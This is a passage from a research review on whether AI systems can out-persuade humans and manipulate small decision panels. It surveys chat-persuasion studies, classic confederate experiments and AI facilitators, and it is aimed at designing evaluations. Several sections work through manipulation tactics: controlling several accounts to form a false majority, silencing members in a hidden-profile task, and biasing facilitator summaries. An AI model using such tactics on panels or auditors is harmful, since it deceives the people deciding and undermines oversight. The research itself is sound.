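| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) |

AI was still 1.5 points ahead of the humans (0.5 to 2.4), so some of its effect was real and lasting. This is evidence against the idea that participants had only told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear. But about 85% of the effect had gone. In the donation experiment, where people received another £1 after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on the new decision. The follow-up was not preregistered.

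How much the fading matters for a panel depends on when the panel decides. If it votes at the end of the session, the manipulation would have its full effect, and the verdict stands even if every member later returns to their earlier view. A panel that meets again after several months to confirm its decision would have a good chance of reversing a manipulated verdict, provided that nobody has acted on it and the manipulator isn't there the second time.

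### Was it a fair contest?

Some features of the design favoured the AI. The models had instructions to lead with facts, which an earlier study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had found to be the most effective strategy. In that study, models told to emphasise facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told simply to be persuasive, according to the technology news site DIGIT, and they also beat models that used stories or appeals to the listener's values. The human persuaders did not start with that advice, but the coached debaters saw it because their coaching included the AI's instructions, and they still lost by 4.1 points.

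The advice also seems unlikely to have helped the other humans much. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, values or listening than on facts. Those conversations were about as persuasive as the fact-led ones. Perhaps a person who types 54 words at a time can't fit in enough facts for the strategy to work.

The ban on pasting is a more serious problem. The platform blocked copying and pasting for everyone, so that no human could secretly use text from an AI. The human persuaders also could not type while they waited for a reply, so they had to compose every message on the spot. A lobbyist preparing for an important text conversation would write polished paragraphs in advance and use them, and the debaters, who had researched the issues beforehand, could have done the same. Since speed and volume account for so much of the AI's lead, the rule handicapped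 people where they were weakest. Hackenburg and colleagues concede that it may have slowed them down, but defend it as necessary for a clean comparison. A fairer rule would let people paste from documents that the researchers had checked in advance.

No salespeople, negotiators or politicians took part, and the researchers agree that such people might do better. Debaters train to impress judges, which is different from changing the mind of the person they are talking to. All the persuaders were also strangers to their audience, as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge. People trust a friend or a colleague in ways they don't trust an anonymous person in a text chat, and the members of a real panel are often colleagues.

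They are less willing to concede that the lack of faces and voices matters. They agree that humans might be more persuasive in person, but cite earlier research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text for political messages, and in which high-quality listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. That evidence is relevant but limited, because neither finding covers a room where several people can see each other's reactions.

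The experiments address some other concerns better. Participants had volunteered for paid surveys and many returned for several conversations, but AI also outperformed human persuaders in participants' first sessions. Human persuaders' results did not decline when they worked through many conversations in a row. Slightly more people dropped out after meeting a human than after meeting an AI in the first two experiments, but AI still did better under pessimistic assumptions about those who left.

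This leaves a solid result about a narrow situation, in which strangers exchange typed messages about public policy and one of them can write five times as much as the other. Whether the result holds outside the laboratory is disputed, and Linch doubts that it does.

### Political consultants and written messages

An earlier experiment removed the difference in speed by comparing single written messages. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked eight American political consultants to write messages of under 200 words for and against three propositions, and asked GPT-4 for messages of about the same length. In late 2023 they showed the messages to 4,955 people, half Democrats and half Republicans. Each person read three messages from the same kind of author. Some of GPT-4's messages imitated a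 partisan of one party or the other, but this made little difference overall, so the figures below are for the version without role-play.

| What the message argued | GPT-4's lead over the consultants, in points |
|---|---|
| US elections are rigged | 4.1 |
| Deportations are a good solution | 3.4 |
| Vaccine mandates are a bad response | 6.3 |
| US elections are not rigged | 0.9 |
| Deportations are a bad solution | −0.1 |
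| Vaccine mandates are a good response | 1.5 |

GPT-4 was clearly ahead of the consultants on two of the three right-leaning messages. It was probably ahead on the third, about deportations, but that lead was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. On the left-leaning messages, GPT-4 and the consultants were about level. All eight consultants were Democrats, because the researchers had trouble recruiting conservatives. The consultants therefore trailed GPT-4 only when they argued for the other side.

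Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether the consultants had put less effort into positions they disliked, and found that their right-leaning messages were as long as the others. But length is a poor measure of effort, and the researchers accept that people may just be worse at arguing against their beliefs. They also point out that consultants rarely write 200-word arguments alone, and instead work in teams, sometimes for weeks, and often on slogans or speeches.

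The experiment used only 18 human messages, three for each position. Thousands of readers make the estimates for those particular messages fairly precise, but one bad message out of three could produce a gap of several points. The experiment therefore provides a limited human baseline, even though the writers were professionals. It does suggest that a test should let its experts argue for something they believe, or choose people who are used to arguing either side, because someone trying to capture a panel would not hire an advocate who found the cause distasteful.

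*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a larger and newer study, compares AI with professionals' finished work instead. In two survey experiments with 19,145 people, seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Advertisements are a sensible benchmark for an election because campaigns already buy them, but they are less useful for a panel because an advertisement has to work on everybody and can't answer an objection.

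### Debates in front of judges

In all of these experiments, the persuader was the only one trying to influence the audience. A manipulator on a panel would usually face someone arguing back, so formal debates are a closer comparison.

IBM's Project Debater, an early system built to debate people live and described in *Nature* in 2021, could not match the rhetoric of professional debaters. Language models have since caught up. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) set Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, against 20 experienced human debaters in 100 Oxford-style debates, in which two sides argue for and against a motion. Each debate had six turns. Five people read each anonymised debate, picked a winner and scored both sides on 11 qualities.

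Llama won 51.2% of the time, which would be 256 of the 500 judgements, and came 6th out of 21 on average score. The win rate is less precise than it would be with 500 independent judgements, because five people rated the same text of each debate. If those five had always agreed, there would effectively be only 100 results, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 41% to 61%. Llama scored better than the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, and about the same on convincingness, evidence and originality.

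That contest was much closer than the one between AI and the champions in the chat experiments. The model was older and weaker, which could be the whole reason, but the task was also different. Llama had an opponent who could attack its claims, and the raters were judging a performance instead of receiving a message aimed at them. Their own opinions still tended to move towards the side they thought had won, whether that was Llama or a person. This could partly be because raters award the win to the side they have come to agree with.

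Five raters judged each debate separately and never discussed their decisions. The experiment is therefore fairly direct evidence about panels that pool private judgements. It provides no evidence about panels whose members confer, where a rater who noticed a weak argument could tell the other four, or a confident rater could talk the others out of their doubts.

### Do professionals know what persuades?

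Using experts as a baseline assumes that persuasive expertise exists and that researchers can find the people who have it. Job titles are a poor guide to one part of this expertise, the ability to predict which messages will persuade people. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, measured the effects of 172 real campaign messages on 21 issues. They then asked 1,524 people who work in politics and 21,247 members of the public to predict which messages had worked.

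Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) reports that political professionals and laypeople both did barely better than chance. Laypeople overestimated the messages' effects, but once the researchers adjusted for this, the professionals were not meaningfully better at telling strong messages from weak ones. Neither long experience nor expertise on the issue helped. The professionals seem to have been suitable people to test, since 91% of them reported being directly involved in developing messages.

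Academic theories don't do much better. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analysed 617 advertisements that 51 American campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. The advertisements differed in strength. Those for lesser offices in 2018 shifted vote choice by 2.3 percentage points on average, and the true effects had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. But the features that scholars and campaigners believe make advertisements persuasive, such as a negative tone, new facts or appeals to anger, hardly predicted which ones were strong, and what worked in 2018 did not reliably work in 2020. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that campaigns should spend over a tenth of their media budgets on experiments.

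In contrast, academics and behavioural science practitioners predicted more accurately than laypeople in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, which asked 1,034 people how seven messages about face masks would affect Democrats and Republicans. Everyone still overestimated the messages' effects. The study by Broockman and colleagues deserves more weight, at least for politics, because it covered 172 messages on 21 subjects rather than seven on one.

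Predicting an average effect is also a different skill from persuading someone in conversation. A consultant has to guess how thousands of strangers will react to a fixed text, while a negotiator can try something else when the other person hesitates. A panel test requires skill at persuading in conversation, which someone could have even if they were hopeless at predicting average effects.

The chat experiments give mixed evidence about that second skill. Every selected or professional group did better than random laypeople. But the canvassers, despite having had thousands of conversations, did no better than tournament winners from a survey website, and selection may explain only part of the winners' success. If persuaders' true abilities have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, as Hackenburg and colleagues estimated across their groups, even a perfect tournament that kept the top tenth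 would raise the average by only about 1.2 points. The winners were 2.5 points ahead of ordinary laypeople. Better pay, more practice or chance could explain the rest, or laypeople may differ from each other more than that estimate implies.

Some people's arguments seem consistently more appealing than others'. *Women, the intellectually humble, and liberals write more persuasive political arguments* reports that writers' personal characteristics predicted how persuasive readers found their arguments. However, readers may find an argument persuasive without changing their minds, and the study concerned written arguments.

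Researchers who want a skilled human for a panel test should therefore select people by measured results rather than profession. Canvassers, champion debaters and crowd workers could all compete in the same trial rounds in front of real groups, and researchers would choose those who changed the most verdicts. This would require far more participants than the one-to-one tournament did.

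## What planted human participants do to groups

Social psychologists have been planting confederates in real groups since at least the 1950s. They hardly considered persuasive talent when choosing the confederates. But unlike the one-to-one experiments, these experiments put several people together, and they show how much influence a person can have with very little skill.

### One person against a majority

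In the best-known of these experiments, described in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) gave groups of seven to nine male students a very easy task: to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a standard line. All but one of the students were confederates, who gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 rounds. The real participant heard nearly all of them answer before his own turn.

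The 123 participants answered wrongly in 36.8% of those rounds. Another 37 students, who wrote down their answers without hearing anyone else's, were wrong 0.7% of the time. Of the 123 participants, 24% never gave a wrong answer, while 27% did so in at least 8 of the 12 rounds. The error rate ranged from 33% to 43% across three quite different colleges, and chance could explain those differences.

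The pressure also lasted. Asch's participants were wrong 35% of the time in the first six rounds with a false majority and 38% of the time in the last six. By contrast, Claude's lead in the quiz by Liu and colleagues faded as people caught it in falsehoods. Asch's confederates also gave false answers, but there were several of them and they all gave the same one.

In a 1955 article, Asch described what happened when he changed the number of confederates or gave the participant some company.

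| What the participant faced | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| One confederate who disagreed | Almost none |
| Two confederates | 13.6% |
| Three confederates | 31.8% |
| A full majority | 36.8% |
| A full majority, plus a partner who answered correctly | About a quarter of the rate without a partner |
| A full majority, plus a dissenter who was even more wrong | 9% |

A lone manipulator on a panel starts in the weakest of these positions, because one person who simply contradicts everyone else has almost no effect. The manipulator has to win over a second and a third member before the three of them can put much pressure on the rest. An AI system that controls several accounts could skip that step. Researchers compared human and AI majorities directly in 2026.

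The partner's behaviour mattered as much as his presence. In one version he answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority. During those six rounds, 18 of 27 participants stayed completely independent, but when he switched, participants' errors immediately rose to about the level of people who had never had a partner. Errors rose less when the partner instead left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean. So someone who wants to break a stubborn panel member might gain more by converting that member's ally than by removing the ally.

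Asch's setup best models the capture of a panel that needs a unanimous verdict and has one holdout left. It fits majority rule less well, because the confederates would have won before the participant spoke. Participants who gave in were not always convinced. In interviews afterwards, some said they had decided that they were wrong and the others were right. Others had suspected an optical illusion, or that everyone was copying the first speaker, but went along anyway. A secret ballot would probably protect a panel against members who go along despite their doubts, but not against members who come to believe the majority is right.

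### A stubborn minority

A manipulator's side will usually be outnumbered. In *Influence of a Consistent Minority*, Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux (1969) put two confederates in each group of six and asked everyone to name the colour of 36 blue slides. When both confederates called every slide green, 8.42% of the other members' answers were green, significantly more than in control groups without confederates. When the confederates said green 24 times and blue 12 times, the figure was 1.25%.

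In a group with four real members, that is about 12 green answers out of 144 when the pair was consistent and about 2 when it was inconsistent. If the 12 had been spread randomly across the slides, green would have won a majority of the six votes on roughly 4% of them. The effect is real, but this is a poor way to control a panel's decisions. The slides were plainly blue, though, and the confederates offered no reasons. A pair who argued for a defensible position on a disputed question might do much better.

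A minority might also change what people privately think without changing what they say. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) asked participants about the afterimage, the patch of colour seen on a white screen once a slide has gone. The colour they reported shifted when the researchers presented the confederate as representing a minority view, and it shifted more once the confederate was absent. The same researchers replicated this, though an independent replication would be more convincing. If the effect is real, a panel test should ask members for their views privately, and again after the manipulator has left.

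### How many committed people it takes

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tried to find the smallest minority that could overturn a convention a group had already settled on. They recruited 194 people online and formed 10 groups of 20 to 30. In each round the software paired people at random, showed them a photograph of a face, and asked each to type a name for it. Partners gained 10 cents each if their names matched and lost 10 cents each if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. Confederates planted in each group then all began typing a different name, and kept typing it until the end.

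In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the members, an average of 6% of the other people were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25% or more, between 72% and 100% of the other people were using it. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. In one matched pair of groups, the minority succeeded in the group with one more confederate and failed in the other.

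Centola and colleagues explain the sudden change with a simple model in the paper's supplement. Each person remembers the names that their last *M* partners used and types whichever was most common. With an *M* of about 12, the model predicted roughly 80% of people's actual choices. If 21% of the group uses the new name, a person with 12 random encounters would see it at least seven times, and so switch, about 0.5% of the time. At 25% the chance is about 1.4%, nearly three times as high. Each person who switches also makes the new name more common for everyone else, but it spreads only above a threshold, where people who switch lead others to do so faster than they return to the old name. In large simulated groups the threshold was about 24%.

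The threshold depends on how much people value each name. In the model, a person multiplies how often they have seen each name by how much they value it. If 60% of recent partners used the old name and 40% used the new one, but the person likes the new name twice as much, the scores are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so the person switches. When everyone likes the new name twice as much, a minority of under 10% is enough. Longer memories raise the threshold, to about 40% when people remember 100 encounters.

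Centola and colleagues say that 25% is not a universal figure. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, also studied tipping thresholds in the laboratory, but their participants' preferences gradually changed, so the experiment doesn't test the 25% result.

The naming game result is most relevant to panels that care more about agreeing than about what they agree on. It does not show that one manipulator in a panel of five (20%) must fail and two (40%) must succeed. Participants in the game earned money by matching and had no reason to prefer a name except that others were using it, whereas a panel member is supposed to care whether the verdict is right. Participants also saw one partner at a time and didn't know how many people held out, while panel members can see the whole group at once.

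### A mood that spreads

*Ripple Effect* (Barsade, 2002) focused on the mood a planted participant displayed rather than their opinions. One drama student joined 29 groups of two to four business undergraduates, with 94 participants in total. Each group acted as a salary committee with 30 minutes to divide a limited pot of bonus money. Every member represented one employee, and if the committee failed to agree, nobody got a bonus. In each group, the student played one of four characters: cheerful and energetic, calm and warm, hostile and irritable, or depressed and sluggish.

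The actor's mood spread to the other group members. On a 9-point scale, their mood improved by 0.41 when he was pleasant and worsened by 0.26 when he was unpleasant. Observers who watched videos of the participants, and could not see the actor, also rated people as happier in the groups where he was pleasant (2.75 against 2.33 on a 5-point scale). Unpleasant moods were no more contagious than pleasant ones. The actor did not behave neutrally in any group, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of his pleasant behavior from the harm of his unpleasant behavior.

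It's less clear whether he divided the groups. Groups whose members ended up in a better mood had less conflict (a correlation of −0.48 using the mood members reported and −0.42 using the mood observers saw). They also shared out the money more evenly, at least by the observers' measure of mood. But the causation could run the other way, since people who are getting along tend to be happier. Barsade didn't directly compare conflict between groups with a pleasant actor and groups with an unpleasant one, and members' ratings of each other's cooperativeness were almost unrelated to which kind they had met (a correlation of −0.06).

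The actor gave the same speech word for word in every condition and changed only his facial expression, voice and posture. A skilled human in the room can use all of these but a chatbot that can only type can't, so a text-only panel test would leave out one way a person might beat an AI.

### Disruptive members and the "bad apple"

A manipulator who wants to divide a group might just be unpleasant or lazy. *How, When, and Why Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Felps, Mitchell and Byington, 2006) reviewed research on group members who persistently withhold effort, express negative feelings or break norms of respect. Most of the relevant evidence came from personality tests. In a study of 51 manufacturing teams, for example, teams whose least agreeable member scored lower on agreeableness had more conflict (r = −0.51) and performed somewhat worse (r = 0.32). That member's score predicted conflict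 better than the team's average did.

Felps and colleagues considered this evidence inadequate because it is a person's behavior that upsets a team, and someone with a difficult personality can often behave well for a while. The obvious remedy was to plant someone who would behave badly. The plans for a doctoral project on bad apples included a laboratory study with confederates, according to an abstract on Grantome, a database of research grants.

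In *Ruining It for the Rest of Us*, a December 2008 episode of the radio programme This American Life, Felps described a study in which an actor joined small groups as a jerk, a slacker or a depressive. By this account, the other members were behaving like the actor within 45 minutes. Coyle (2017), in *The Remedy for Bad Apples*, adds that there were 40 groups of four and that the actor reduced the quality of almost every group's work by 30% to 40%, whichever part he played.

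The 30% to 40% figure is widely repeated, but Coyle doesn't explain how anyone scored the groups' work, how many groups served as controls, or how much results varied. Alabama State Bar's *Is One Bad Apple Too Many* attributes the figure to the 2006 paper, which is a literature review. The figure may well be right, but it should count as something a researcher told journalists, and it would be unwise to use it to estimate how much damage a disruptive AI or a disruptive expert could do to a panel.

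One of the 40 groups did well whatever the actor tried, which he attributed mostly to one member, whom Coyle calls Jonathan. Jonathan responded warmly to each provocation and then asked the others what they thought. University of Washington's *Rotten to the core* (2007), a press release about the review, says that one or two good workers can't undo the harm that a bad one does. One group doesn't refute that, but it suggests that the outcome depends on who else is on the panel, and researchers should expect a few panels to be much harder to divide than the rest.

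There is firmer evidence, although it comes from a dissertation. In *The bad apple spoils the bunch*, Bradley (2008) trained a confederate to be disagreeable in some teams and not in others, and also varied how much team members depended on each other for information, goals and rewards. The disagreeable confederate damaged the way teams worked, partly by worsening their mood. Teams whose members depended on each other showed more stress, measured by the hormone cortisol in their saliva, but they worked together better, although Bradley had expected the damage to be greater in those teams. A manipulator who only makes a panel uncomfortable may therefore fail to divide it if the members need each other to finish the job.

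### Keeping evidence out of the discussion

A disruptive member can harm a group without changing anyone's opinion, by stopping members from sharing what they know. According to *The Bad Apple*, a Coding Horror blog post that retells the radio interview, groups with the actor communicated less and failed to share relevant information. Psychologists study this with a standard exercise called the hidden-profile task. Each member of a group holds a different part of the evidence, and the best choice is clear only when they combine it.

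Suppose four people choose between proposals A and B. All four know three advantages of A and one of B. Each also knows one advantage of B that the others don't. Every member initially prefers A, by three advantages to two, but the group's combined evidence favours B by five to three.

Now suppose one of the four is a saboteur who wants A. If the saboteur keeps quiet about their own fact, B still wins four to three. If they also keep one other member from speaking up, the proposals tie. If they keep two from speaking up, A wins three to two. To win, the saboteur has to affect what others say as well as withhold evidence, perhaps by mocking the first new fact someone raises or calling for an early vote.

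A task like this would suit a panel test because the researchers know the right answer and can count how many facts the members share. They could then distinguish a panel that heard all the evidence and was persuaded to choose A from one that never heard the case for B. The task would also reward the skill that o3 lacked in the policy game by Moore and colleagues, since a good saboteur has to find out who knows what before deciding whom to interrupt.

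Counting facts also helps to tell disruption from useful disagreement. Felps and colleagues excluded members with divergent opinions from their definition of a bad apple because such people may improve a group's work. Asch's dissenters, for example, made the group less unanimous, and the real participants made far fewer mistakes as a result, even when the dissenter was further from the truth than the majority. On a measure of spread alone, that would look like successful division. A panel test that scores division should therefore record whether the panel's decisions got worse as well as whether its members moved apart.

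### Scripted confederates and free experts

All of these confederates had instructions that limited how hard they could try to influence the group. Asch's had one short briefing and one rehearsal. They had to speak clearly, but they were not to argue with the participant, look straight at him or pretend to be surprised by his answers. Centola and colleagues' confederates could only type a name. Barsade's actor, who had no stake in the result, trained much more intensively, but the training was meant to keep his behaviour the same from group to group. He memorised stock replies, suggested the same sum of money whenever anyone asked, made concessions in fixed steps and avoided starting any decision about the bonuses.

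These rules are meant to expose every group to the same influence. If Barsade's actor had been free to fight for the largest bonus, he would have changed his arguments along with his mood, and the experiment could not have shown which of the two affected the group. But the results then depend on the chosen script. In the colour experiment, two confederates got almost seven times as many green answers with one script as with the other. Neither result estimates what two determined people could have achieved if allowed to talk about the slides.

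An unscripted manipulator could start by working out whom to approach. Asch found that participants who gave in to the majority early usually kept doing so, and about 27% gave in most of the time. If the same proportion held for panel members, a panel with four ordinary members would have a 72% chance of including at least one such person (1 − 0.73⁴). People who yield to a unanimous majority may not yield to one skilled talker. But if they do, an unscripted manipulator could find such a member early and use their agreement to put pressure on the next one, while a scripted confederate would treat all four alike.

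Paying by result would change the planted person's goal. Barsade's actor succeeded if he stayed in character, so he had to remain hostile even in a group where hostility wasn't working. If his pay had depended on the group's decision, he could have switched to charm after five minutes.

Practice might matter less, since coaching produced no clear improvement in the elite debaters Hackenburg and colleagues tested. Manipulators would also learn more slowly from groups, because a half-hour session produces a single verdict and they may never find out which remark decided it.

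Working without a script could make some people worse at influencing a group. Moscovici regarded consistency as the most important part of a minority's style, according to Simply Psychology's *Moscovici and Minority Influence in Psychology*, and an expert who keeps adjusting their position to suit each listener may look inconsistent to a panel that hears every version. Livelier acting may not help either. The majority played a more active part in Asch's earlier experiments, and as far as he could tell this made no difference to the results. Researchers therefore can't assume that an expert will beat a good script, which is a reason to consider including a scripted confederate alongside the expert in a new panel test.

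Letting experts act freely would also require a larger experiment. One actor can serve in 29 groups when the aim is to hold everything constant, but the results then partly reflect that actor. Estimating the human ceiling requires many experts, each with several panels, because researchers also want to know how experts differ.

The human baseline also has to have as many manipulators in the group as the AI test does. Several students told to call out the same wrong answer may put more pressure on a holdout than one skilled negotiator. If an AI controls three members of a panel, the fair human comparison is a team of three people who have practised together.

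## Experiments that put AI into human groups

Researchers have recently begun to give AI systems the role that human confederates used to play in group experiments, and also the role of discussion chair. Almost none of these AIs had instructions to steer the group toward a particular verdict. Researchers told them to help the discussion along, to be agreeable or disagreeable, or simply to take part, and usually compared their groups with groups that had no AI. The experiments are good evidence that AI can change how a group talks and what it decides, but they rarely show whether a person in the same role would have had a larger effect.

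The ratio of AIs to people also matters. A single AI among several people is in the position of someone trying to manipulate a panel. When a group has several AIs and only one person, that person is more like the lone participant in Asch's experiments. There is no other human for the AIs to win over or turn against a colleague, or for the person to ask for a second opinion.

### Facilitators and the right answer

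A facilitator guides a discussion without having a vote. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested AI facilitators on a hidden-profile task, where members have to pool their private facts. They recruited 138 groups of three people, who chatted by text and then voted for the best of three job candidates. A third of the groups had no facilitator and another third had one that wrote to everybody. In the remaining groups, each member had a facilitator whose messages only that member could see.

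When someone posted a message, GPT-5 scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how much they would help at that moment: summarising the discussion, prompting a quiet member, and arguing for an alternative to the group's favourite. The facilitator sent the highest-scoring intervention if it scored above 70. The facilitator was not told which candidate was right.

With each kind of facilitator, 26 of 46 groups (56.5%) voted unanimously for the right candidate, compared with 15 of 46 (32.6%) without one. Combining the two kinds gives a gain of about 24 percentage points (95% interval roughly 7 to 41). Groups with a facilitator were also much more likely to vote unanimously for any candidate, right or wrong. Members whose facilitator wrote to the whole group revealed an average of 2.3 of the six private facts about the right candidate, while members without a facilitator revealed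 1.7.

A manipulator could use the same three interventions. A facilitator who wanted the wrong candidate to win could prompt the members most likely to praise that candidate, leave facts that count against the candidate out of the summaries, and play devil's advocate only when the group was heading for the right answer. Nobody in this experiment tried that, and misleading a group this way might be harder than helping it, because members can notice when a summary omits what they just said.

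Even the benefit of AI facilitation may not be general. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* is a larger experiment, with 281 groups of five or six people and a harder task that included some adversarial information. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* cites it as evidence that facilitation may not reliably improve a group's performance.

Córdova and colleagues deliberately left out a human facilitator, because most groups meet without one and hiring one is expensive. This makes sense for testing whether AI facilitators are useful, but it leaves open whether a good human facilitator would have led more than 26 of the 46 groups to the right answer.

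### How neutral facilitators moved real money

The charity experiment in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* is more worrying, because its AI facilitators changed what groups chose when there was no right answer. In the main study, 225 groups of three divided a budget between three charities after five minutes of text chat. Each group did this three times with different charities. One round had no facilitator, one had an AI that mostly summarised, and one had an AI that looked out for common failures of discussion and often asked questions. Both AIs were versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The groups' choices decided how the researchers split real donations, totalling $7,200 across this study and a smaller one.

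The average allocation to one charity, the Global Fund for Women, was 5.5 percentage points lower with the questioning facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one. The consensus score did not change significantly. It depends only on how closely the three members' allocations match, so it may not change when all three shift together. The score also had little room to rise, because the median group already scored 91 out of 100 after its first discussion.

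Nobody had told the facilitators to favour or oppose a charity. After reading the transcripts, the researchers suggest that the facilitators shifted allocations by repeating unusual proposals. Suppose two members want to give a charity 40% and the third suggests 10%. In an ordinary chat, the others might ignore the 10%. A facilitator that restates everyone's position puts the 10% next to the other figures, perhaps more than once. The 10% can then act as an anchor, a number that pulls people's estimates towards it, and it may look more reasonable because a neutral party has repeated it. If the first two members lower their figure to 35% as a compromise, the charity loses money even though nobody argued against it. Groups also had a reason to compromise, because those that agreed more had more weight in the final payout.

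This account also fits the finding that the facilitators moved allocations most for charities on which people already disagreed. But it can't be the whole explanation, because repetition should help unusually high proposals as much as unusually low ones, and this charity lost money with both facilitators. The larger drop also came with the facilitator that asked questions, not the one designed to summarise, although the gap between them could be chance. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, and the cause of the drop is still a guess, though the drop itself is unlikely to be chance (*p* < 0.001).

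The paper also states that participants trusted the process more when a facilitator was there, but the evidence for this is weak. Participants rated how satisfied they were, whether they felt heard and how well they thought the group worked, but the surveys had no question about trust. With a facilitator, average ratings on those three questions were either the same or 0.1 points lower on a five-point scale. Participants did clearly report that they preferred the rounds with a facilitator. That is still a reason for concern, because people who like their facilitator may not think to check whether the facilitator is biasing the result.

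In the smaller study, which compared three AI models in 68 groups, participants preferred the two models that wrote the most, Gemini and GPT-5 mini, to Claude 4.5 Haiku. Gemini wrote about 540 words per five-minute discussion and GPT-5 mini about 580, while Claude wrote less than half as much. The three humans in each group together wrote between 100 and 120. So the volume that seems to have given AI its lead over the debaters in one-to-one chats doesn't necessarily annoy a group, at least when the AI has an official role. An ordinary member who wrote five times as much as everyone else put together might be less welcome.

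Neither study included a human facilitator. The researchers explain that professionals rarely run five-minute meetings, and that using one AI throughout avoids differences between facilitators. But a human baseline needs to measure those differences. Human chairs also summarise, and they may repeat odd proposals just as often. If they do, the 5.5 points would be the effect of having a chair, and using AI would only make that chair cheaper.

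### A person in the mediator's job

One large project did give people and AI the same job. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that reads what group members have written about a political question and drafts a statement they might all accept. The members criticise the draft and the system revises it. Human mediators also wrote statements. The experiments had 5,734 participants.

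Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human version 56% of the time, according to *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health). Participants found the AI's statement clearer, better at presenting the majority's position, and about as good at including the minority's. Discussions with the AI mediator also reduced disagreement within groups, while those without a mediator did not.

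This is the right kind of comparison for a panel test, because the humans and the AI did the same task for the same sort of audience. However, it measured whose statement people liked, not who could steer a panel to a conclusion chosen in advance. Steering a panel would take a different skill, writing a statement that leans one way but that members still accept. The 56% result is also a narrow win, so better mediators could have reversed it.

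*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* reviews several other comparisons of human and AI facilitators in which people rated the AI's contributions favourably. These resemble a real panel less, because they covered single messages, tightly controlled turns or one specialised kind of dispute rather than a free discussion that ended in a decision.

### AI as an ordinary member

Early models were poor at gaining influence in groups where they had no special role. For *Testing the Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans* (2024), Flamino, Modi and colleagues ran games in which six humans, six AI agents, or three of each debated and tried to reach a consensus. The agents stayed on topic better than humans, but people found them less convincing and less confident than other humans. *Beyond Static Responses* (2025), a review that seems to describe the same games, reports that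 humans were six times more likely than the agents to influence other people's opinions.

The mixed games are a useful model for a panel test because human and AI persuaders competed for the same listeners in the same conversation. However, the humans were ordinary participants, and the agents ran on GPT-4 and Llama 2. Newer models do much better in one-to-one conversation, so the sixfold gap is probably out of date.

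*The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a test of division. The researchers analysed data from 905 people who had joined ten-minute text discussions in groups of three. The groups ranked survival equipment, debated an ethical dilemma or wrote something creative. Some groups were entirely human, and others included one or two AIs with ordinary first names. The researchers did not tell participants that these members were AIs, and had instructed each AI to be either supportive or contrarian.

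Contrarian AIs reduced psychological safety (people's sense that they can speak up without being punished) compared with all-human groups. They also lowered the quality of the discussion, as judged by outside raters. Supportive AIs improved discussion quality and left safety unchanged. These effects did not depend on how well participants could spot the AI.

Yan and colleagues measured psychological safety, satisfaction, discussion quality and each person's own performance. A group with less psychological safety is probably easier to divide, but the researchers did not measure whether members' views moved apart or whether the group failed to decide. The experiment also can't separate the effect of an AI teammate from the effect of a contrarian one, because nobody in the all-human groups was told to be contrarian. They could have separated the two by giving the AI's instructions to a human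 confederate, like the disagreeable one that Bradley trained.

*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, by Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), shows that AI confederates can pass as human. In the study, 786 people judged whether their teammates had been human. They labelled 32% of the AIs as AI, but also 28% of the humans, a difference that could be due to chance. Researchers running panel tests could therefore compare human and AI manipulators by text without the panel knowing which it had. But the participants weren't warned that an AI might be present, and a panel whose job is to audit AI systems would be more suspicious. The groups and tasks also match those of the larger experiment, so the two papers probably share many participants and should not count as independent evidence.

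An AI member can also influence a group by choosing what the group talks about. In *LLM-based bot broadens the range of arguments in online discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) added a bot to groups of four or five people discussing the use of AI in healthcare. The bot had a list of arguments the researchers had compiled from a survey of 66 experts. After two, five and eight minutes, it compared the conversation with the list, picked a missing argument at random and asked whether the group had considered it. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 1,786 and 2,611 participants, and compared groups that had the bot with groups that didn't.

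| | Distinct arguments per group without the bot | With the bot |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 14.7 | 16.2 |
| Second experiment | 15.4 | 16.2 to 17.4, depending on the bot's label |

Groups with the bot raised one or two more arguments after it suggested three. Telling people that the bot was an AI made no significant difference. Participation did not become more equal, and in the second experiment people rated the discussion as less representative when the bot was present.

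The bot chose at random among the missing arguments, so it did not favor any verdict. A manipulator could use the same method to supply only the missing arguments for one verdict, and each contribution would look like a helpful question. Whether this would change a panel's decision is unknown, since Vuk and colleagues focused mainly on the range of arguments, how evenly people took part and how representative the discussion felt.

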